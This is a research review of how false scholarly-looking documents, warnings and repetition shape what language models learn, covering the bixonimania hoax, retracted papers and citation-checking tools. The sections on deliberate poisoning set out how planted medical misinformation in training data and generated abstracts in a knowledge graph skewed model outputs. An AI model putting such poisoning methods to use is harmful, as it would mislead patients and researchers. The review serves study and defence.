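How detailed a label was seems to have mattered more than whether it described quality. A detailed topic label helped as much as a detailed quality score, although a document's topic has little to do with whether it is right. Adding a detailed quality score to the web address did not help further by the end of training. These results fit the idea that labels help a model sort its training text, but they provide little evidence that it learned which sources to believe. The researchers also note that the last part of an address often summarises the page, which reveals some of the words that follow.

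### Training documents marked as false

Models may adjust their learning little for a document's credibility, since even an outright warning that its contents were false had little effect in one study. In *Negation Neglect*, published in May 2026, Mayne and colleagues trained models on documents that called their own claims false. Belief in those claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with a rise to 92.4% without the warnings, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase.

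Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had found much the same with different false claims in *Believe It or Not*. They had a language model write roughly 40,000 documents, such as academic papers, news articles and textbook passages, that all treated one false claim as true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the style and tag experiments, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. To measure belief, they asked the model questions related to the claim and had another model judge whether its answers matched the false version or the true one.

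In one variation, the researchers began every document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, they added a longer introduction identifying the false parts. A third described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These prefixes reduced belief only in egregiously false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims, such as that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour. Yet when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were not.

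The unreliable tag in Krasheninnikov's experiment reduced learning, while a plain English warning mostly did not, probably because the models' earlier training differed. The model in the tag experiment had already seen many cases in which definitions with that tag led to wrong answers. The model in the warning experiments could interpret the warning but had no comparable training in learning less from text that followed one. It still had to predict every sentence of the false document, and making the claim more probable in general was an easy way to do that.

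Telling the model to pretend had a much stronger effect. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began by stating that a set of claims was false and that the model must act as if they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model did not believe the claims. They attribute this to training strengthening the model's ability to play a role without changing its normal answers. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief in some tests but did not reliably prevent it.

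Publishers usually mark retracted articles clearly, but a model could still learn the withdrawn findings if the marks work like the warnings in these experiments. However, the experiments used thousands of documents for each claim, and a retracted article may be one of only a few that report its result. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, belief typically began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

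### Changing the people and institutions in a document

Slocum and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing authority markers in training. They had Claude make targeted revisions to the false documents, changing as little else as possible, and trained a separate model on each version.

| Change to the documents | Effect on belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| Use well-known, credible people and institutions | No difference |
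| Use invented but believable people and institutions | No difference |
| Remove all affiliations and signs of credibility | No difference |
| Replace technical language with everyday language | Somewhat lower on some tests |

Models learned a claim no better from a document that credited it to a famous university than from one that credited it to nobody. In separate tests, it did matter whether the documents stated the claim directly and whether they agreed with one another.

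The result for everyday language resembles Llama 2's preference for formal style, but its cause is less certain. Belief fell most on a test that presented the true and false versions in highly technical language, which may have been less familiar to a model trained on everyday language. The rewriting also changed more than the style, often making the documents more generic.

This experiment could have missed a real effect of credibility. So many documents repeated the same claim that belief in the plausible claims was already high on the simplest test, which left little room for a famous name to increase it. The new documents also didn't contradict one another. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the model had to choose between two versions with equal support, so even a weak preference could decide which one it favoured. A famous name may matter when a model sees a claim only a few times and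 a rival claim about as often.

No published experiment appears to have added references, DOIs or ranking badges to training documents and measured whether a model then gave their claims more weight. Li and colleagues' method could be adapted to test this. All the biographies could be written in one style, with a DOI on half of them and none on the versions that contradict them, and researchers could vary whether the DOI came before or after the facts. The experiment would need to test the model's existing associations with DOIs without teaching it new ones, because Li and colleagues showed that a model can quickly learn to favour an arbitrary label.

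Existing evidence doesn't show that the forty references in the imaginary article on herbal extract would make a model learn the article's false claim more firmly. The formal style might help slightly, but the number of other documents that repeat the claim would probably matter much more.

### What quality filters do with academic style

Style can also affect training earlier, when developers choose which documents to include. They commonly train a small program, called a classifier, to distinguish a few high-quality documents from many ordinary ones. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), they then rank all candidate documents by how strongly they resemble the high-quality set and keep only the top fraction.

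Other classifiers score educational value. To build FineWeb-Edu, the collection of web pages that Fan and colleagues used, the developers had Llama 3 70B rate about 400,000 samples from 0 to 5, trained a simpler program to predict those ratings, and kept only pages that scored at least 3. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter filter that kept the top 50% of text by educational score in one phase of training and the top 35% in the next.

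These scores can depend on a document's style, and they don't measure whether it is true. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that an educational classifier gave text a higher score after it was rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. A document that would have failed the filter could therefore pass after such a rewrite. Anyone with a language model can rewrite documents this way, including the attackers in the data-poisoning experiments described later.

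Wikipedia style differs somewhat from academic style. The Solar Open classifier rates whether text suits primary and grade school pupils, so it might give a dense, technical research article a lower score. A false article written as a clear encyclopedia entry could score higher than one with an abstract, numbered sections and forty references. None of these sources reports how the filters treat references or DOIs.

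Filters can also increase the influence of formal text without making a model trust any single document more. Suppose 100 formal articles recommend the herbal extract and 300 forum posts report that it did nothing. If a filter keeps 60 of the articles and 30 of the posts, two-thirds of the remaining documents favour the extract, up from a quarter. The model would learn the false claim mainly because it appears more often. If formal documents now match most of the data, training could also strengthen the model's preference for their style.

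Text can pass a filter without careful imitation. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes planting comments on web pages to see how many would reach a training collection. At the quality-filtering stage, 47.1% of the pages with comments survived. The study did not test academic style, so it is unknown whether scholarly-looking comments would have done better.

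*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filtering seems to make less difference as developers use more computing power for pretraining, but that it should remain important when computing power is scarce. If developers filtered less, a polished style would give false articles less of an advantage, but more unpolished false documents would also enter the training data.

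## Cases and experiments in which false scholarly documents misled AI systems

In the spring of 2024, a medical researcher in Sweden published four documents about an eye disease she had invented, and several chatbots described the disease to users as real. Two of the chatbots did so before either research paper was online, so the case doesn't fully support the conclusion often drawn from it, that AI systems fall for anything that looks like a research paper. Controlled experiments, tests with retracted papers and the history of a meaningless phrase suggest other explanations, mainly repetition and the absence of any source contradicting the false claim.

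### The invention of bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg made up an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how text on the open web ends up in a chatbot's answers. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she invented a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to rank both highly as sources. She also mentioned the disease in blogs, which are open to the software that collects training text. Any doctor should have found the name odd for an eye condition, because "mania" is a psychiatric term.

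Two blog posts appeared in March 2024, followed by two papers on the server Preprints.org. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) describes software that recognises the disease from the colour of the eyelids with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a trial in which people who kept a special lamp at home developed pinker eyelids than people who didn't. Both preprints had an abstract, a list of references and a real DOI. Each list included three titles that named the disease, which gave the impression that earlier research on it existed.

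Osmanovic Thunström left many signs that none of this was real. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "lying loser". The results section of the software paper calls the software's accuracy impressive "as this entire paper is made up", and the trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals". The stated funder was the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". Other signs required some knowledge to notice. For example, the trial sorted its participants into skin types lettered up to Z, but the real scale runs from I to VI.

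NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* reports that the papers started with such statements, but the plainest ones are in the methods and results. The software paper's abstract contains none of the jokes, and the trial's abstract contains only the odd skin types. A search system that fetched only an abstract would have given the model what looked like a serious medical summary.

### What the chatbots answered, and when

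Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026, and other outlets took most of their details from that report. The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, and NDTV gives the same date for Gemini's. The server's record of the software paper, credited to Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), shows when the server received and posted the manuscript.

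| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Two blog posts describe bixonimania |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot calls it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributes it to blue light |
| 15 April 2024 | Preprints.org receives the software paper |
| 26 April 2024 | Preprints.org posts the software paper |
| 27 April 2024 | Perplexity states that one person in 90,000 has the disease |
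| 6 May 2024 | Preprints.org posts the trial |
| 27 November 2024 | The journal *Cureus* publishes a paper that cites the trial |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the trial |

The Star attributes the chatbots' answers to the papers' resemblance to real medical writing. This resemblance can't explain what Copilot and Gemini told users on 13 April, because the server had not yet received a paper. At most, they were relying on the blog posts. The explanation fits Perplexity better, since its figure appears in the abstract that the server had posted the day before. But one of the blog posts asked in its title how many people suffer from bixonimania, so that post may already have contained the figure.

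ChatGPT also told users whether their symptoms fitted the disease. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that some questions put to chatbots mentioned bixonimania by name, while others asked only about eyelid colouring due to blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms without naming the disease, she first got more ordinary suggestions, such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. According to the headline of *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, ChatGPT diagnosed thousands of people, but the article gives no count.

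### From a preprint into a journal

In the *Cureus* paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied dark circles around the eyes in 250 patients at an Indian hospital. They found that patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 for those with mild ones. In discussing screens, they wrote that bixonimania is "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure", and cited the trial. Their reference includes the joke in the trial's title, "an RCT with an r-BS design".

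*Cureus* retracted the paper after *Nature* contacted the journal. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* quotes the reason given in the retraction notice, "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". Preprints.org then withdrew the trial (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) for "fabricated and non-authentic content" after it had been online for almost two years. The server has also taken down the software paper.

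Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made the models more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, but she reports no comparison of answers before and after November 2024, and the chatbots were already describing the disease as real seven months earlier. Single answers would be a poor basis for such a comparison because they can change within days. Tangermann reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT called bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", then described it as real a few days later. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information, and Google told *Nature* that Gemini's answer came from an older model.

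### What the case leaves open

Osmanovic Thunström demonstrated how false information travels, which was her aim. To show that scholarly form made the difference, she would have needed a second invented disease that appeared only on ordinary web pages. The blog posts accidentally provided a similar test, and chatbots accepted the disease when those posts were the only source.

Nothing on the web contradicted the documents, either, because nobody had heard of bixonimania. A careful doctor could still have been suspicious of the lack of case reports and textbook entries, since a disease affecting one person in 90,000 would have about 90,000 patients worldwide. A chatbot that summarises whatever a search returns has no comparable way of detecting that such records are missing.

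A model may repeat a false medical detail without having seen a document that supports it. In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues gave six models short patient descriptions that each included one invented test, sign or disease. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their answers, depending on the model and the prompt. Some of the answers about bixonimania may therefore have been made up in response to the word in the question. Gemini's mention of blue light suggests that it drew on a source, unless the user mentioned blue light first.

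It is also hard to tell whether the answers came from training or live search. Developers usually finish collecting training text months before they release a model, so the April 2024 answers almost certainly came from search or from the question itself. Answers from 2025 and 2026 could have come from training or search. Scientific American quotes Osmanovic Thunström mentioning both routes, and her experiment wasn't designed to distinguish them.

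A better experiment would invent many diseases and assign each at random to one combination of three features.

| Feature | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Plain web page | Preprint with references, a university and a DOI |
| Contradiction | None | One page from a medical body that calls the disease unknown |
| Copies | One | Five, on different sites |

This gives eight combinations. With 80 diseases, each combination would have ten, and the effect of scholarly form would be the difference in acceptance between the 40 diseases described in preprints and the 40 described on plain pages. The facts about a disease would have to be the same in both forms. Another 20 diseases with no documents would show how often models treat an unfamiliar word as a real disease. Researchers could run the test on a private collection of documents so that no patient would read them. To study training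 separately, they could fine-tune a model on the same documents and question it with search turned off.

### Deliberate poisoning of medical data

Data poisoning means planting false or harmful documents where a model will learn from them or retrieve them. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues tested how little misinformation it takes to poison a model. They trained small models from scratch on The Pile, a public text collection, after replacing some of it with false medical articles written by a language model. Clinicians then judged the models' output without knowing which model had produced it.

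In their smallest attack, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training text with vaccine misinformation. For a model with four billion parameters, that was one million of 100 billion tokens, or about 2,000 articles. The model produced 4.8% more harmful content as a result. In a smaller model, the same share of misinformation raised harmful content by about 7%, and ten times that share raised it by only about 11%. The poisoned models scored as well as the others on standard tests of medical knowledge, so the tests didn't reveal the damage. When the researchers replaced much larger shares of the text, the models also produced more harmful content about medical topics that the false articles hadn't covered.

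In this attack, unlike in the bixonimania case, the false articles appeared alongside a great deal of accurate writing on the same subject, because the Pile contains many reliable texts about vaccines, including articles from PubMed Central. The false articles still had an effect, though a modest one at the lowest dose, so competing sources reduce the danger but don't remove it.

Yang and colleagues attacked a different kind of system, a knowledge graph, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. This one was a database of relations, such as "this drug is relevant to this disease", that software had extracted from 3,818,528 medical papers. Researchers use such graphs to look for new uses of existing drugs. Yang and colleagues generated abstracts that each linked a chosen drug to a chosen disease, and measured how far the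 drug rose in the graph's ranking of candidates. One false abstract per pair moved 71.3% of the pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

One abstract can outweigh nearly four million papers because most of those papers have nothing to do with any particular drug and disease. A drug and disease that few papers discuss together have few links to compete with a new one. Yang and colleagues also report that their abstracts had better perplexity than ChatGPT's, which means that a language model found the wording more predictable. They infer that people couldn't easily detect the abstracts, but that needs a test with human readers, because a specialist could still find a fluent abstract's claim suspicious.

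Neither experiment measured the effect of authority markers. Alber and colleagues didn't compare false articles that had references and journal names with plain ones. Yang and colleagues always used abstracts, because the graph is built on them. Their experiment can't show whether a better journal or a longer reference list would have increased the damage.

### Retracted papers

A model may draw on a retracted paper without having access to the retraction notice. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 papers, 30 times each. All the papers had attracted wide public attention and were retracted or otherwise in doubt. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received relatively high scores.

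They also extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. It answered yes, or leaned that way, about two-thirds of the time. Some of those answers may have been right, because a retracted paper can contain true statements, but at least one of the claims it endorsed had been known to be false for more than a decade. A weakness of the quality test is that it asked for a score without asking whether the paper had been retracted, and a model that works from memory can't know about a retraction that came after its training. Still, people who use a chatbot to review the literature would rarely think to ask about retractions separately.

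Web access doesn't automatically solve the problem. Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Five answers referred to retracted papers, and only three advised caution. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked four research tools about the same 21 papers.

| Tool | Retracted papers cited, out of 21 |
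|---|---|
| Consensus | 18 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 |
| Perplexity | 11 |
| Elicit | 5 |

None of the four mentioned a retraction. Consensus later added retraction records to its search. When the magazine repeated its questions, it cited only five of the papers. The earlier failures therefore probably had more to do with missing retraction data than with deference to scholarly form. The tests can't settle this, because none of them included similar papers without the scholarly markers.

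### Vegetative electron microscopy

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri of Queensland University of Technology traced the phrase in a 2025 article for *The Conversation*. It seems to have begun with two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised them read across two columns of print and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other.

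The phrase reappeared in two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019. A translation error could explain this, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By the time Snoswell and colleagues wrote, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. One was the subject of a contested retraction, and Elsevier issued a correction to another.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers concluded that the phrase most likely reached the models through Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use for training. Authors who used such a model to write or translate may then have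 put the phrase into new papers, which later models could learn from.

The test shows that the models had stored the phrase, not that they believed the technique exists. Training rewards a model for continuing a passage from a 1950s paper with the words of the paper's faulty digital copy. The history is still useful because the phrase had no argument behind it and no one was trying to spread it. It began as a scanning error and survived because copies of it went uncorrected, as few people write that a technique doesn't exist until someone has claimed to use it.

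### How much of the harm came from scholarly appearance

The evidence allows a rough ranking of the causes of harm in these cases, but not a percentage for each, because none of the studies varied scholarly form while keeping everything else the same.

Chatbots probably accepted bixonimania as a real disease mainly because no other source contradicted it. Copilot and Gemini described the disease when there were at most two blog posts about it, so they needed neither a scholarly-looking source nor much repetition. According to NDTV, chatbots began to change their answers once articles calling the disease a hoax were online. This also suggests that the lack of a competing source mattered, but the evidence is weak because the companies had also released new models and may have corrected this particular answer.

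Repetition explains more of the harm that arises in training. Alber and colleagues' false articles had an effect even when the training data also contained accurate material, and the effect grew with the number of false articles. Schuster and colleagues found a similar pattern when models read conflicting documents, where a second copy of a weak source could outweigh a better source. Repetition may also explain why the nonsense phrase spread, but nothing contradicted that phrase either, so the effects of repetition and lack of contradiction are hard to separate.

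The clearest effect of scholarly appearance was to get false claims into places that plain web pages don't reach. Yang and colleagues' attack depended on software that reads abstracts. Banchhor and colleagues cited the trial but not the blog posts, and dermatologists would seldom cite a blog for a medical fact. That citation brought bixonimania into a peer-reviewed journal and PubMed Central, where people and AI systems look for reliable information. Scholarly form may also have made the models more likely to accept false claims, as Omar and colleagues' results with hospital notes might suggest, but the bixonimania case adds almost no evidence for this.

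The imaginary article on the herbal extract would be less likely to mislead a model than bixonimania was, because a search would return many other documents on treating colds, some of which would contradict it. Far fewer documents cover a rare disease or a little-studied drug, so a single well-placed paper making a false claim about one could be most of what a model finds.

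## Checking whether citations, identifiers and journals are genuine

The research tool Consensus cited far fewer retracted papers after it added retraction records to its search. Software can check most other authority markers in a similar way, by comparing them with public databases. A full check of one reference has six steps:

1. Extract the reference and split it into title, authors, venue, year and identifier.
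2. Resolve the identifier, which means following it to a registered record.
3. Compare every detail in the reference with that record, or search for the title if there is no identifier.
4. Look up retraction and correction notices.
5. Check the journal against lists of accepted and suspect titles.
6. Read the cited work to see whether it supports the claim.

Even the last step shows only that the source makes the claim, not that the claim is true.

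### Finding and matching the record

Errors in extracting citations can make genuine ones look fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper, which reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of language-model research led nowhere. The software had added stray text to the ends of valid DOIs and had extracted no citations from 16 of the surveys. None of the 939 citations behind the 17% figure was fabricated. When İlter took the references from the surveys' source files instead of the PDFs, 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated.

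For the second step, the DOI Foundation's site shows whether a DOI leads anywhere, and Crossref or PubMed supplies the registered title and authors. Checking only whether a DOI resolves catches made-up DOIs, but it misses real DOIs attached to the wrong reference and can't test references that have none. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tried this check alone on a mix of real references from machine-learning papers and false ones, most of which they made by altering real references or having a model invent them. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who studied how evidence affects confidence.) The check caught 22% of the false references and wrongly flagged 4% of the real ones. More than half of the real references had no DOI.

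Comparing all of a reference's details with the record for its identifier exposes a hijacked identifier. Topaz and colleagues used this method to audit medical papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software fetched the record for each identifier and scored how closely the text matched. It then searched for suspicious titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex (a free index of research) and Google Scholar. It labelled a reference as fabricated only if none of the four had the work, and about 91% of the references with that label were fabricated.

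Small alterations are harder to catch. The models that Kim and colleagues tested did worst on references with another paper's authors or a title changed by one or two words. Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and automated author comparison flagged only two of them. Denny and colleagues had to check references like these by hand, and they think this takes more work than reviewers can reasonably do.

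A strict comparison has the opposite problem, because a correct reference may not match the record. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 13% of 997 sampled papers existed both as a preprint and as a published paper, including 45% of those in quantum computing. The two versions can have different years and venues. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) therefore ignores such differences and counts only non-existent works and substantially wrong author lists.

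Databases also have gaps. When Zhao and colleagues searched for references by title in OpenAlex and a similar index, about 5% had no match. Removing non-academic sources cut this to 2.3%, and extracting the titles more carefully cut it to 1.5%. So most of the references that failed the first search were neither fabricated nor wrong.

### Looking up retractions

Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database in 2023, and its free lookup service now returns those records along with the notices publishers register.

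How well a lookup works depends on the database. In *Evaluating Approaches for Identifying Retracted Articles and Retraction Notices*, Bakker, Reardon and colleagues tested eight health databases in August 2024. PubMed's index identified 94.6% of the retracted items it held, compared with 40.6% for Embase.com and 34% for PsycINFO. EndNote and Zotero, reference managers that many researchers rely on for warnings, rarely identified more than 64%.

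OpenAlex seldom misses a retraction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked a random sample of retracted papers and found that OpenAlex flagged 392 of 397. But *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), a study of public records by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, found that OpenAlex also marks 94.5% of retraction notices as retracted research. Software that discards everything marked as retracted would therefore lose most of the notices that explain what was wrong with the papers.

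The same study found that Crossref's own records and Retraction Watch agree on only 72% of the papers that at least one of them lists as retracted. Of these papers, 1,798 appear only in Retraction Watch and 20,458 only in Crossref's records, so a careful checker needs both. Typing errors can also hide a notice. One Crossref entry gives the update type as "retration", so a search for "retraction" misses it.

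No database can report a retraction that hasn't happened. The bixonimania trial would have passed this step for almost two years.

Looking up a paper is more reliable than relying on a model's memory. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted well before the models' training ended. The models said that 82% to 88% of them had not been retracted. When they did recognise a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. They rarely claimed that a sound paper had been retracted, doing so in 28 of almost 49,000 answers.

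Developers could run the same lookup on training data. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, 79% of which have no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection.

### Checking the journal

The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) lists journals that meet its standards, and Cabells sells access to a list of suspect ones. Abalkina's Hijacked Journal Checker lists more than 400 cloned or captured journals.

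A list of accepted titles leaves out legitimate journals that are new or haven't applied, and it can include bad ones. Many publishers listed in DOAJ accepted Bohannon's flawed paper in 2013, though DOAJ later made its journals reapply under stricter rules. A list of suspect titles is always somewhat out of date, because starting a new journal takes less time than investigating one. If a journal is on neither list, checking them doesn't show whether it is genuine.

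A hijacked journal can pass a check because it uses a genuine journal's title. To catch it, a checker has to compare the real journal's web address with the one the DOI leads to, or the real publisher with the Crossref member that registered the DOI. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes the databases behind five reference checkers but names no list of suspect journals for any of them.

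### How the four kinds of false authority fare

| Check | Invented citation | Real identifier on the wrong work | Paper in a predatory journal | Retracted paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier resolves | Usually fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| All details match the record | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| No retraction notice | Nothing to look up | Usually passes | Usually passes | Fails if the database has the notice |
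| Journal is not suspect | Usually passes, because it names a real journal | Usually passes | Fails if the journal is on a list | Usually passes |
| Source supports the claim | Nothing to read | Fails | Usually passes | Usually passes |

The easiest checks therefore catch errors that language models make by accident, but do little against a publisher who registers false or worthless papers correctly. If the imaginary article on the herbal extract appeared in a predatory journal, all its formal details could be correct, and it would fully support a sentence saying that the extract halves the length of a cold.

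### False alarms

Badalova and Mayr ran the five checkers on 104 references that they had verified by hand.

| Checker | Problem references caught, of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, so the ranking could easily change, but every tool flagged more than a quarter of the real references, partly because the databases they search cover only some publications. For instance, HalluCiteChecker searches three databases that mainly cover computing and physics, while *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a tool that queries Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

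Kim and colleagues tested how well language models check references, mostly without access to a database. The last column below is a new calculation of how many flagged references would really be false if 2% of all references were false, the rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Checker | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Flags that would be correct |
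|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

If 20 of 1,000 references were false, Claude Opus 4.7 would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag about 151 of the 980 real ones, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. False references may be rarer than that. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references on arXiv in August 2025 were to works that don't exist. At that rate, only about one flag in 44 would be correct.

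Searching databases helped GPT-5.1 catch more false references but did not reduce false alarms. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing, although real papers are often missing from one database or another. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or a detail clearly conflicts with the record. The last row of the table shows a version of this approach, in which a rule-based program settles the clear cases and passes the rest to a model. They developed the program alongside the benchmark, so its result probably overstates how well it works.

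GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on real papers from 2024 and 2025, presumably because it had not seen many of them in training. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data is more recent, showed almost no rise. False alarms were also common on the *CiteAudit* (2026) benchmark, where commercial models such as GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the genuine references, according to The Decoder.

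In *GhostCite* (2026), 392 of the 400 references that the software flagged as invalid really were. This looks much more accurate, but the references came from models asked to produce reading lists, and about half of all the references they produced were invalid, so even a mediocre checker would usually be right when it flagged one. The eight mistakes are typical for such software: four sources that weren't papers, three poorly indexed works and one from outside the field.

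Citation checks can mistake genuine references for fabricated ones. Kim and colleagues report that ICLR, a leading AI conference, rejected papers with confirmed fabrications in 2026 but acknowledged a significant rate of false alarms, which can lead to honest authors being accused. If a language model used such checks to filter its sources, false alarms would make it ignore genuine ones, most likely those that are new or obscure. A system that discarded every reference it couldn't find would in effect favour well-indexed journals.

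### Does the source support the claim?

Support is a matter of degree. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) uses six grades:

- The cited paper is unrelated to the claim.
- It covers a related topic but doesn't discuss the claim.
- It discusses the claim, but the citing sentence gets its figures or interpretation wrong.
- It states the opposite.
- It supports a weaker or narrower version of the claim.
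- It fully supports the claim.

Software can do reasonably well at finding claims that need checking. *GANDR* (2026) describes a checker that, in a legal test, found 87.5% of the claims that two people had agreed were not fully supported, and 80% of its flags were correct. It was much worse at identifying what was wrong. When choosing among four labels, it agreed with the people 46% of the time, while they agreed with each other 88.5% of the time.

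Other checkers are far stricter than people. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), one checker rated 32 of 100 sampled claims as supported, while two human readers rated 78 and 82 as supported. The checker marked one answer's figure of 1.38 as contradicting the source's 1.37, but the source gave both figures, for two definitions of heart complications, and the answer had reported them correctly.

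The choice of test examples can also make a checker look better than it is. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) set a checker to catch 90% of mismatches created by pairing claims with the wrong passages from a paper. At the same setting, the checker caught only 37% of the claims people had judged unsupported in a more realistic collection. In actual citation errors, the cited paper is usually on the right subject but says something slightly different from the claim.

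The 11 people who tried the checker in *RefVerifier* (2026) found it useful but were wary of accepting a "Support" verdict without looking at the source themselves.

### What AI search and research agents do

Independent tests suggest that AI agents don't reliably carry out these checks. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash web search and the titles and first authors of 931 papers, then asked for the full references. Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail, and accuracy was much lower for recent papers than for famous ones. When the researchers fetched the registered records and had the models revise their answers, the share rose to 78.3%. The correct details had been available from the start, so the models had evidently not been comparing their answers with the records.

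Agents are better at citing works that exist than at citing works that support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations by three models working as research agents on biomedical questions. Every identifier led to a real work, but a language model judged that only 37.4% of the works fully supported the claim beside them, while 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% were the wrong paper. A second judge, also a language model, put the last figure at 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support further into a paper.

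*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a similar result from Wu and colleagues, who found that the cited sources did not support about 30% of the individual statements made by GPT-4o with web search. Models seem no more reliable at checking for retractions. According to *Dead Science Walking* (2026), ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. Newer models may do better, but the improvement from 50.9% to 78.3% came from adding a separate checking step without changing the models.

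Cost is unlikely to prevent these checks. Russinovich and colleagues checked the references in one venue's papers for about four cents per paper. That price covers only whether the cited works exist and are credited to the right authors. Reading each source would cost more, and many are behind paywalls.

### Automated lateral reading

All the checks on a document's identifier and metadata compare it with records that its own publisher supplied. Professional fact-checkers also use lateral reading, which means consulting other sources about the document. An agent reading the herbal-extract article could search for complaints about the journal, look for other trials of the extract, and check whether later papers cite the article with approval or to refute it.

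Since 1873, lawyers have had Shepard's, which Tesseract Academy describes as a service that lists the later cases citing a judgment and shows whether any of them overruled it. An ordinary citation count doesn't show whether later work rejected a source, and authors often cite papers that have already been retracted. For 391 heavily cited retracted papers, 29% of the citations with a known date came after the retraction.

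Gracia's study shows how much outside information can help. It used 59 passages of European Union law whose errors the EU later corrected. Five models were shown the original and corrected versions side by side and asked which applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When each version had a label giving its date and showing whether it was a correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time, but the smallest was right only 65% of the time.

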